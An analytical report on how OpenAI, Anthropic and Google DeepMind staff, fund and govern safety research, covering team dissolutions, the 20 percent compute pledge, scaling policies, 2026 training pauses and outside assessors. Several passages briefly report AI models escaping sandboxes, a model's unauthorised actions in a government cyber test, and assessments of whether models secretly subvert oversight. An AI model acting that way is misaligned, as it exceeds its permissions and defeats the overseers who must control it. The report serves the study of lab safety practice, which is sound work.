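Some of his team's projects went to Mission Alignment, a new group under Joshua Achiam. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the group was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that when OpenAI disbanded this group too, Achiam said the research was "wrapping up". He became the company's chief futurist and resigned five months later.

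Mission Alignment was a team of seven people promoting OpenAI's mission, so it was hardly a replacement for Superalignment, a technical alignment group, though Gizmodo describes it as what seems to have been Superalignment's successor. Counting closed teams therefore exaggerates the damage to alignment research. It may understate the damage to policy research, since any project that moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment lost its team twice in 16 months. One policy researcher left OpenAI soon after AGI Readiness closed because they saw no place to continue that kind of work there.

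### The 2026 merger and the dispute over Preparedness

In July 2026, OpenAI reorganised its safety teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that all of them would report to Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports Chen's explanation that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

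Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Gizmodo found no direct evidence for the suspicion that Chen's reason was a cover for trimming safety procedures to speed up releases. A more generous explanation, and a plausible one, is that the industry is young and the points where it needs safety checks keep moving. But each reorganisation is also disruptive, and Wired reported that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's strongest models were in a messy one just as those models were escaping their sandboxes.

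In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness. OpenAI denied this and said that the team's leaders for each subject all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget understood that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness but that nothing else had changed. The Financial Times report and OpenAI's denial differ less than they seem to, because both have separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks, as Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) notes, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

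Part of the arrangement may already have been more than a year old when the Financial Times described it. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of Preparedness, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025 to become an "intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams already shared Preparedness's work.

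Constantin's more serious criticism is that no single team now tracks catastrophic risk as a whole. OpenAI says Jain does, but alongside every other safety duty. A dedicated head of preparedness might be quicker to notice a danger that spans subjects, such as a model that can both break into computers and improve itself. Brockman argued the opposite, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. He said that stronger technology needed more robust safeguards and that the restructuring would tie safety, security and model development more closely together. One source said staff were increasingly anxious that the company was not focused enough.

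OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra in October gives Chen and Brockman some support, because a safety finding shaped it. But the Hugging Face break-in had happened in the meantime, and it would have made executives more attentive to safety however the company was organised.

### Separate or integrated

One argument for a separate safety team is that its researchers can spend years on a problem that no current model has, because their promotion doesn't depend on the next launch. The team's leader can also tell the chief executive that a model is unsafe without first persuading the person who built it. Critics of the reorganisations at OpenAI, Google and Meta told Axios in 2024 that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

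The companies reply that a separate safety team is isolated. Researchers who work beside the people training a model see it early, use the same chips and can change the training rather than only report on it. OpenAI's trouble in 2026 supports this, because staff saw the warning signs weeks before the leaders responsible understood them. More direct communication between the people who notice a problem and those who can stop a training run would have helped.

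OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that separation alone doesn't secure resources. The team had a famous leader, a promised share of compute and control over what it studied, but it still had to get its chips from a company that wanted to use them for other work.

Integration can crowd out long-term research even if nobody decides to neglect it. Suppose each release needs ten safety researchers for six weeks. Two releases a year would take 12 weeks of their time and leave 40 for other research, while eight would take 48 and leave four. In the memo, Chen gave faster releases as a reason for integrating safety with research, but integration threatens long-term research most when releases are frequent. The lab can avoid this by hiring more people or automating release work. If automation cut the work to two weeks per release, eight releases would take 16 weeks, which would leave time for long-term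 projects unless managers used it for more releases.

Two years after OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, its list of safety teams still included long-term subjects such as scheming. The argument about drift depends on how often launches interrupt work on these subjects, which the list doesn't show.

Where safety researchers sit and who controls their budget are separate decisions, though the dispute treats them as one. A lab could place safety researchers with the training team but reserve some of their time and chips, and let them appeal to a board committee if a manager took either away. They would then have early access to the model without the release schedule determining their agenda. The pledge to Superalignment was a reserve of this kind, but the team had no way to enforce it.

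### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's best-known safety teams look more like Superalignment in its first months than like OpenAI's present structure, because each field has a senior sponsor who protects it. Leike, who joined after leaving OpenAI, leads alignment researchers, and Chris Olah, a cofounder, built up interpretability. Anthropic's founders have not split publicly as Sutskever and Altman did, so it is unclear what would happen to these teams if a sponsor fell out with Amodei.

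Amodei's decisions also show how much depends on the chief executive. He let safety staff take their time over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in November 2026 he announced the transfer of more than 100 people to safety work, which he could presumably reverse. Safety staff at Anthropic evidently have influence, but these two cases don't show that they have the authority to overrule a manager who disagrees.

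Google DeepMind has had fewer public disputes, so there is less evidence about who controls its safety research. Its interpretability researchers decided themselves to turn away from sparse autoencoders in 2025, with no sign that a product manager ordered it. That suggests the team has real control over its mix of research. This is in some tension with second-hand reports that safety researchers there struggle for resources, though a team can choose its own topics and still be short of chips. Google had also spread safety and responsibility staff among other teams by 2024, according to Axios. There may be fewer public disputes because the structure is more stable or just because less leaks out.

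### Boards, trusts and owners

A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Altman, reportedly because they believed he had misled them. Transformer reports that 95 percent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. He returned within days, and three directors who had focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence lost their seats. The dispute seems to have been about honesty, not research budgets. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the outcome "sealed the deal" for him on a change of culture that already worried him.

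The directors had the legal right to remove Altman but lacked the support of the workforce, and a board has little left to govern if the staff leave. Employees, many of whom own shares, can therefore obstruct an attempt to correct a lab's priorities through its board. Leike, Kokotajlo and two colleagues with similar concerns apparently did not sign the staff letter supporting Altman, but they were far too few to change the outcome.

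OpenAI has since added more oversight. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, controls the company. The board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman and several staff members sat on it at first, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, became chair. Below the committee is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, this group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decisions.

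A committee like this depends on the information that reaches it. One former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. Part-time directors would presumably find this even harder. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, left the company in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The chair was supposed to rotate every year, so she may have already handed it over.

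The committee's authority mainly concerns whether a model is safe enough to release, not how many chips safety research receives. It can still affect research indirectly if executives expect the board to overrule them. For example, if they expect it to block any model without a convincing test for deception, they have a reason to fund research on such a test. No public case shows the committee stopping a release that OpenAI's executives wanted.

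Anthropic designed its structure with some of these problems in mind. Its stock market filing describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the company's directors. The trustees may not directly own Anthropic's stock, so they don't gain from a higher share price as ordinary investors do. On almost everything except electing those directors, the seven cofounders hold 50.1 percent of the vote through a company that owns a single special share, which is enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders can therefore resist investors who want faster growth, while the trust can choose directors who would remove a founder.

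To change a research priority, the trustees would have to elect sympathetic directors, who would then have to persuade Amodei or replace him. This process is reasonable for removing a reckless chief executive but poorly suited to reallocating 5 percent of a lab's chips. The trustees would also remember that most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after its board fired Sam Altman in 2023. Neither arrangement is permanent. The founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but amendments can change it.

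Google DeepMind has nothing comparable, because Google owns it outright. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure and didn't get one. Google's executives can overrule DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, can overrule them. The board also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing, so it is unlikely to spend much time on how DeepMind divides its researchers between interpretability and evaluations. DeepMind's managers probably settle such questions themselves.

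No public account shows a board or trust at any of these companies changing the safety share or the research mix. The best-documented shifts came from researchers (sparse autoencoders) or executives (OpenAI's new investment after the break-in and Anthropic's transfers of staff). The lack of public accounts is only weak evidence that boards have no effect, because their discussions are private and a director's question can make an executive reconsider before any vote.

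### What a stock market listing may change

Public investors will have little direct power over Anthropic because the founders can outvote them. A falling share price could still put pressure on the company through its employees, who are likely to receive much of their pay in shares and whom rivals are keen to hire. If the price fell because Anthropic delayed a model, employees' shares would lose value before any shareholder meeting. Employees can have considerable influence over a lab. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse the board's firing of Sam Altman by threatening to quit.

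At OpenAI the effect may already have begun, since the company reportedly linked the Preparedness change to its own listing. But Axios reports that, as well as the safety leaders, Altman's deputy, the head of revenue and a former chief operating officer all left within about a month. It says that Brockman wanted a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, and one of its sources described the departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Fidji Simo, the deputy, gave up her post because of illness. Because so many leaders left, Heidecke's exit is weak evidence of how OpenAI values safety in particular, even if the listing did influence the reorganisation.

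A stock market listing also brings financial disclosure, as Anthropic's accounts of its compute spending show. If regulators or investors asked companies to report safety research spending separately, managers would have to defend the figure every year to shareholders who thought it too high and safety researchers who thought it too low. Whether spending rose as a result would depend on which group worried managers more.

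### What resignations can show

Outsiders know much of this history because people left the labs. By May 2024, the publication Transformer had counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI. Former employees know things that outsiders don't, but their accounts may not be representative, because people who leave may differ from those who stay, and only some who leave speak publicly.

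A hypothetical breakdown of Kokotajlo's count shows how strong the effect can be. Of his 30 researchers, 12 might have thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, while 18 were content. If two thirds of the unhappy group and one third of the contented group left, there would be 14 departures, matching his figure. If half of the eight unhappy leavers then spoke out and the six contented ones saw no reason to, the public would hear four critics and no defenders, although most of the 30 had been content.

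The departures would also raise the share of contented researchers from 60 to 75 percent (12 of the remaining 16) without anybody changing their mind. A manager who asked those who stayed about priorities would hear less disagreement than a year earlier. Kokotajlo similarly warned Goldman that the majority's opinion shapes which views seem reasonable inside a company. Resignations can therefore influence a company's later priorities, as well as reflect the ones it already had.

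Kokotajlo said that he gave up shares in OpenAI so that he could criticise it. Others may have kept their shares and stayed silent, so public criticism can understate how many staff object. Staff who remain at the company don't necessarily approve of it either. Mikita Balesni wrote while working at OpenAI that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone. His colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that it let him say so, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* recounts.

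Statements from people who leave are most useful when they are specific enough to check. Leike said his team lacked compute, and other sources confirmed it. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". But his letter ranged over several world crises and he planned to study poetry, so it is hard to conclude anything about Anthropic's research budget from it. Tech Brew groups his exit with that of Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, but neither case is evidence of a cut in safety research.

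Some researchers who leave a lab stay in the field. Vallone, Leike and OpenAI cofounder John Schulman all went to Anthropic, although Schulman soon left.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on its safety team. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. All three had publicly expressed alarm about where AI development was going.

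OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. In a later statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that the breach went beyond what the three researchers had described and that it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details. According to Understanding AI, each researcher gave a different account of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said it accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said it accused her of opening an executive's email, using access that the company had given her for recruiting and that she had asked it to remove.

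The evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI had tolerated blunt public criticism from these researchers before, which fits its claim that dissent wasn't the reason. But two of them had also worked closely with outsiders on matters that were awkward for the company, which fits the researchers' claim that it was. OpenAI is asking people to believe an accusation they can't examine, though an employer may have legal reasons to keep a personnel file private.

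The dismissals also tested who can reverse such a decision. The researchers addressed their open letter to board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. OpenAI's research leaders gave the public response and stood by the decision.

Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) quotes another, narrower concern from the researchers' letter, that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors. In November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the worst version of that fear has not come true.

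They also worried that colleagues would become afraid to speak. Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have good reason to deny it, so a denial can't reassure the remaining staff. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, researchers may now prefer projects that need little contact with outside evaluators and don't question the design of the company's main product. If enough researchers chose this way, the mix of research would change without anyone ordering it.

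## Public commitments

Executives who give safety researchers more chips this quarter can take them back next quarter, usually without anyone outside the lab noticing. A public promise can make that harder. It is most likely to change what a lab does if it is specific, if outsiders can check it, and if breaking it has consequences for the lab. A promise to spend $50 million on interpretability next year is specific, unlike "We take safety seriously," which is compatible with any budget. But even the specific promise does little if the lab keeps its accounts secret or if nobody would object to the money being spent elsewhere.

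Even a promise that meets all three conditions can change nothing. If Calder already gives 5 percent of its research compute to safety and promises to continue, its safety researchers get no additional compute. The promise matters only if Calder would otherwise have cut the share later.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

When OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team's work over four years. Labs rarely specify what share of their resources will go to safety, so the pledge looked unusually firm.

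*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on accounts from about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. The team, which had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it, got its computing power from the company's regular quarterly budget and never came close to the promised 20%. Researchers at OpenAI could also request "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned down this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

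Five of the sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then stopped coming to work. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's supply depended more on Sutskever's sponsorship than on the promise, but if the other source is right, even the two together weren't enough.

In a 2024 letter to a group of US senators, OpenAI wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team, and that it was still upholding it. The original 2023 announcement partly supports this interpretation. OpenAI dedicated the compute to aligning superintelligence, called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute. But it also described the team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT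 safer. Compute used for ordinary product safety would therefore not count under the 2023 wording, although it would count as "AI safety", the phrase used in the letter.

The amount owed was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total compute then doubled annually, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth. The readings give very different debts:

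| Reading of the pledge | First year | Fourth year | Four-year total | Share of all compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of 2023 capacity every year | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1%, 2%, 2% and then 15% of 2023 capacity | 1 | 15 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of current capacity every year | 20 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The largest amount of compute OpenAI could have owed is 15 times the smallest. The words "to date" rule out the reading in the last row, that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute. Even under the more generous of the other readings, safety would have had 2.5 percent of the company's compute by the fourth year, because the amount owed stays fixed while the company grows. Nobody could have proved a breach before July 2027, because if most of the compute was due at the end, OpenAI could have given the team a single unit before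 dissolving it and still been on schedule.

The pledge was also very hard to check because OpenAI didn't publish its allocations and the people who knew them had reason to keep quiet. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let the company cancel their shares if they criticised it, and Kahn's sources spoke anonymously. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and was removing it.

After breaking its compute pledge, OpenAI received some bad publicity and a question from the senators, and it may have lost a few researchers. The announcement of the pledge was also a job advertisement, so the company may have had much of the benefit before anyone could ask whether the team had received the chips. The team might have received even less without the pledge, but there is no sign that it ever won an argument over compute by citing the pledge.

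### From threshold to research

Safety frameworks seldom promise a budget. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, instead promised safeguards that depend on what its models can do. Keeping such a promise requires testing the model's capabilities and building the safeguards. As with a legal duty, this creates work for researchers only if no good test or safeguard exists yet.

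The clearest case concerns chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required the third level, ASL-3, for models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use such weapons. ASL-3 included strong resistance to jailbreaks on these subjects, so Anthropic's researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with these weapons. The company activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to make the filters increasingly sophisticated and accurate.

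Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its rewriting, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have reached its present level of protection without something very like the policy.

Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy, so he has a reason to credit it. But he also doubts whether the result was worth all the effort, which makes his account easier to believe. The subject of the research also supports his account, because these filters target rare requests for help with weapons, where the policy had set its threshold, rather than the everyday failures that most affect a lab's reputation.

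Much of the effort was operations rather than research. Engineers had to fit the filters into Anthropic's live systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same filters. These people had different managers and other priorities. In Karnofsky's view, most of the policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly committed to the goal, so a team that endangered it met resistance. Managers inside Anthropic therefore faced pressure to keep the promise long before an outsider could have noticed a problem.

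Publishing a description of the safeguards had a similar effect. After Anthropic released a report on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when someone proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

Anthropic's promise about the same threshold also led to research on better tests. Once Claude could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing a quiz doesn't show that a model would help a novice in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still too ambiguous to settle whether Claude had crossed the threshold. Such trials also take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they finish.

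### Targets that misdirect research

A promise can also draw effort away from better uses. ASL-3 included protecting a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which makes the weights hard to copy because the file is so large. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many kinds of attack.

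Testing schedules more directly affected what safety teams worked on. Anthropic's first policy called for a new round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company doubled this interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over other work.

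The next level of safeguards, ASL-4, caused a different problem. Staff generally took it to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought Claude might well need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without slowing development drastically. Anthropic could either attempt long shots, which would probably waste resources, or make gradual improvements, which would fall short of the promise. Declaring that a model had crossed the ASL-4 threshold could also have stopped the company's work. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

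A severe penalty doesn't encourage safety research if the target is out of reach. Suppose Calder has promised to pause unless it can protect a model from theft, and that a pause would cost it $1 billion. If $100 million of security research raises its chance of meeting the standard from 10 to 80 percent, the research saves an expected $700 million. If the standard is so demanding that the same research raises the chance only from 1 to 2 percent, the expected saving is $10 million. In that case Calder would do better to spend the money on experts who will argue that the model isn't dangerous enough to need the protection.

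### Anthropic's new policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment of potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | No general promise to pause, but delays in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Future safeguards | Levels set out two steps beyond current capabilities | One step ahead, with the most demanding measures recommended to the whole industry |
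| Protection from theft by states | Required at a higher threshold | Recommended to the whole industry |
| ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse | Required | Still required |
| Plans | Little detail about the higher levels | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals |
| Reporting | Mainly documents about individual models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months |

The remaining promises to delay apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic would hold back such a model if the company clearly led the field, or if every competitor with a similar model had strong protections that Anthropic lacked. It admits in the policy that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell whether either condition is met.

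Anthropic said it made the change because the thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It also argued that if it stopped developing AI while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how quickly AI advanced.

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded. The 2023 text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the company widened this exception in 2024 to cover a rival about to pass a threshold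 without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

Many people had understood the policy as a firmer commitment. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of Karnofsky's post, recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. The reader argued that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another reader thought that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but he never saw a voluntary pause as a main purpose of such policies.

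The critics are right that the escape clause doesn't excuse the impression the company gave. But losing the promise to pause may matter less for research priorities than the dispute suggests. The classifier work came from a target that staff thought they could reach, and Anthropic kept that target. The promise to pause mattered most for higher levels, where, by Karnofsky's account, it was producing anxiety about risk assessments and little new research.

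The roadmap is meant to preserve the useful pressure. One of its goals is an automated method of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders who compete for its rewards. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for sabotage and security threats. Both goals require new research, and Karnofsky says the company asked the people involved whether each goal was achievable. But Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress. If it misses a goal, the likely consequences are embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews.

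None of this determines how much safety research the company does. The policy makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for ensuring that its implementation gets "sufficient resources", which is too vague to check. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for the roadmap's goals. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but they came to prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. The policy's change log lists four more versions between April and July 2026, so anyone checking whether Anthropic kept its promises first has to establish which version applied.

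### The cost of going back on a promise

The fiercest criticism came nine months later, on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement, quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the organisers also object to the February change and allege that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. More than 1,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates and a cofounder of xAI. Some want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up.

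The organisers chose a time when a damaged reputation could have cost Anthropic a lot of money. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, the largest stock market debut ever. Investors may have cared about the broken promise and bought anyway, and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had kept it. But if a company can withdraw its best-known safety pledge and still raise this much, its rivals have little financial reason to keep theirs.

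Other penalties may be weak too. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that safety organisations hesitate to criticise Anthropic because they depend on its leaders for money and their researchers may want jobs there. Its claim that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the field's only funders is surely too strong, since governments and foundations also fund some of this work. Still, the people best able to judge whether a lab has kept a technical promise often have a professional interest in staying on good terms with it.

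### Pause pledges at other labs

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks similar to Anthropic's policy within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. Williams and Freund feared that some companies would treat Anthropic's February revision as permission to weaken their own promises without adding anything like the roadmap or the Risk Reports.

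OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges by the summer, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's experts object that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They find that Meta describes its risks in more detail than before and has added provisions on losing control of a model, but has no mechanism for auditing whether it follows its own framework. They also want all three companies to replace loosely worded thresholds with measurable ones.

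The frameworks were generally getting longer as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. A longer framework can prompt more research, since each new threshold needs a test. Google DeepMind's additions on manipulation and misalignment, for instance, give its researchers a reason to develop evaluations for both. A vague threshold prompts less research because a lab can use whatever test it already has.

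### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the best candidate for a case in which a lab followed its safety framework when doing so was expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links that summer's training pauses partly to preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Once OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might meet the threshold, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. Many experiments had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure research environments, and the company gave priority to safety and alignment work. OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs before it started the largest one, which gave it a practical reason to improve its alignment tests.

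It is less clear that a promise caused the pause. OpenAI cites the Hugging Face break-in alongside the threshold and doesn't claim that its framework required it to stop. It concludes that it needs an approach that goes beyond the framework. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company voluntarily informed the government of the delay. The framework named the danger and set a level at which OpenAI should take it seriously, but the break-in alone might have been enough to cause the pause.

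Anthropic had withdrawn its general pause pledge, but it paused as readily as the company that still had a relevant threshold. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had seemed to carry on as normal in August, soon disclosed that it had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It acted after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Incidents explain both pauses better than written commitments do, though some observers credited the July letter from AI company employees.

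A promise might still have made the pauses longer or easier to predict. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than one-off decisions. Predictability would also help safety researchers, who can plan a three-month study around a pause that a rule guarantees but not around one that executives may end after two weeks.

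### Assessors inside the labs

A lab's promises would be much easier to check if outsiders could watch it from the inside. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will use interpretability tools to study models during training. OpenAI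 linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had committed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

The terms fall short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

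Apollo's assessors should still be able to check things that outsiders previously had to take on trust. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, whereas the team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting oversight, that demanding tests don't elicit subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Each claim gives OpenAI a reason to fund research, as a threshold in a framework does, because OpenAI will look bad if Apollo reports that the evidence is missing.

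The published tasks concern models and safeguards, not how many chips or people OpenAI gives to safety research. To check a commitment like the 20 percent pledge, an assessor would need a rule for what counts as safety research, quarterly figures on how chips were divided between teams, and a record of the requests managers refused. METR's staff at Anthropic might be able to see some of this if ordinary employees can, but finding it isn't their main job.

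Suppose an alignment researcher at OpenAI wants to tell Apollo that managers have refused the team's last five requests for compute. If OpenAI hasn't approved the researcher for interviews, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what the researcher said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. But the refusals might never appear in Apollo's reports, because they bear only indirectly on its four claims.

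## Proposals to fix safety research's share from outside

Embedded assessors can report what a lab does, but executives still decide who gets the chips. Several proposals would take part of that decision away from them. Some would set a minimum for safety research or a maximum for capability research. Others would slow capability research and rely on the labs to use the extra time for safety.

### Minimum and maximum shares

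In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. That is more than five times the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic estimated went to safety research in one week of July 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" covers more than safety research.

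A minimum of this kind doesn't determine whether the extra compute for safety comes from capability research or from customers. Gan's reference lab gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. It could comply by moving about 13 points from capability research to safety. It could also move 20 points from customers to safety, which would then have 25 of the 75 points used for research. In that case customers would lose nearly half their compute, while capability research would keep all of its compute and capabilities would advance as fast as before.

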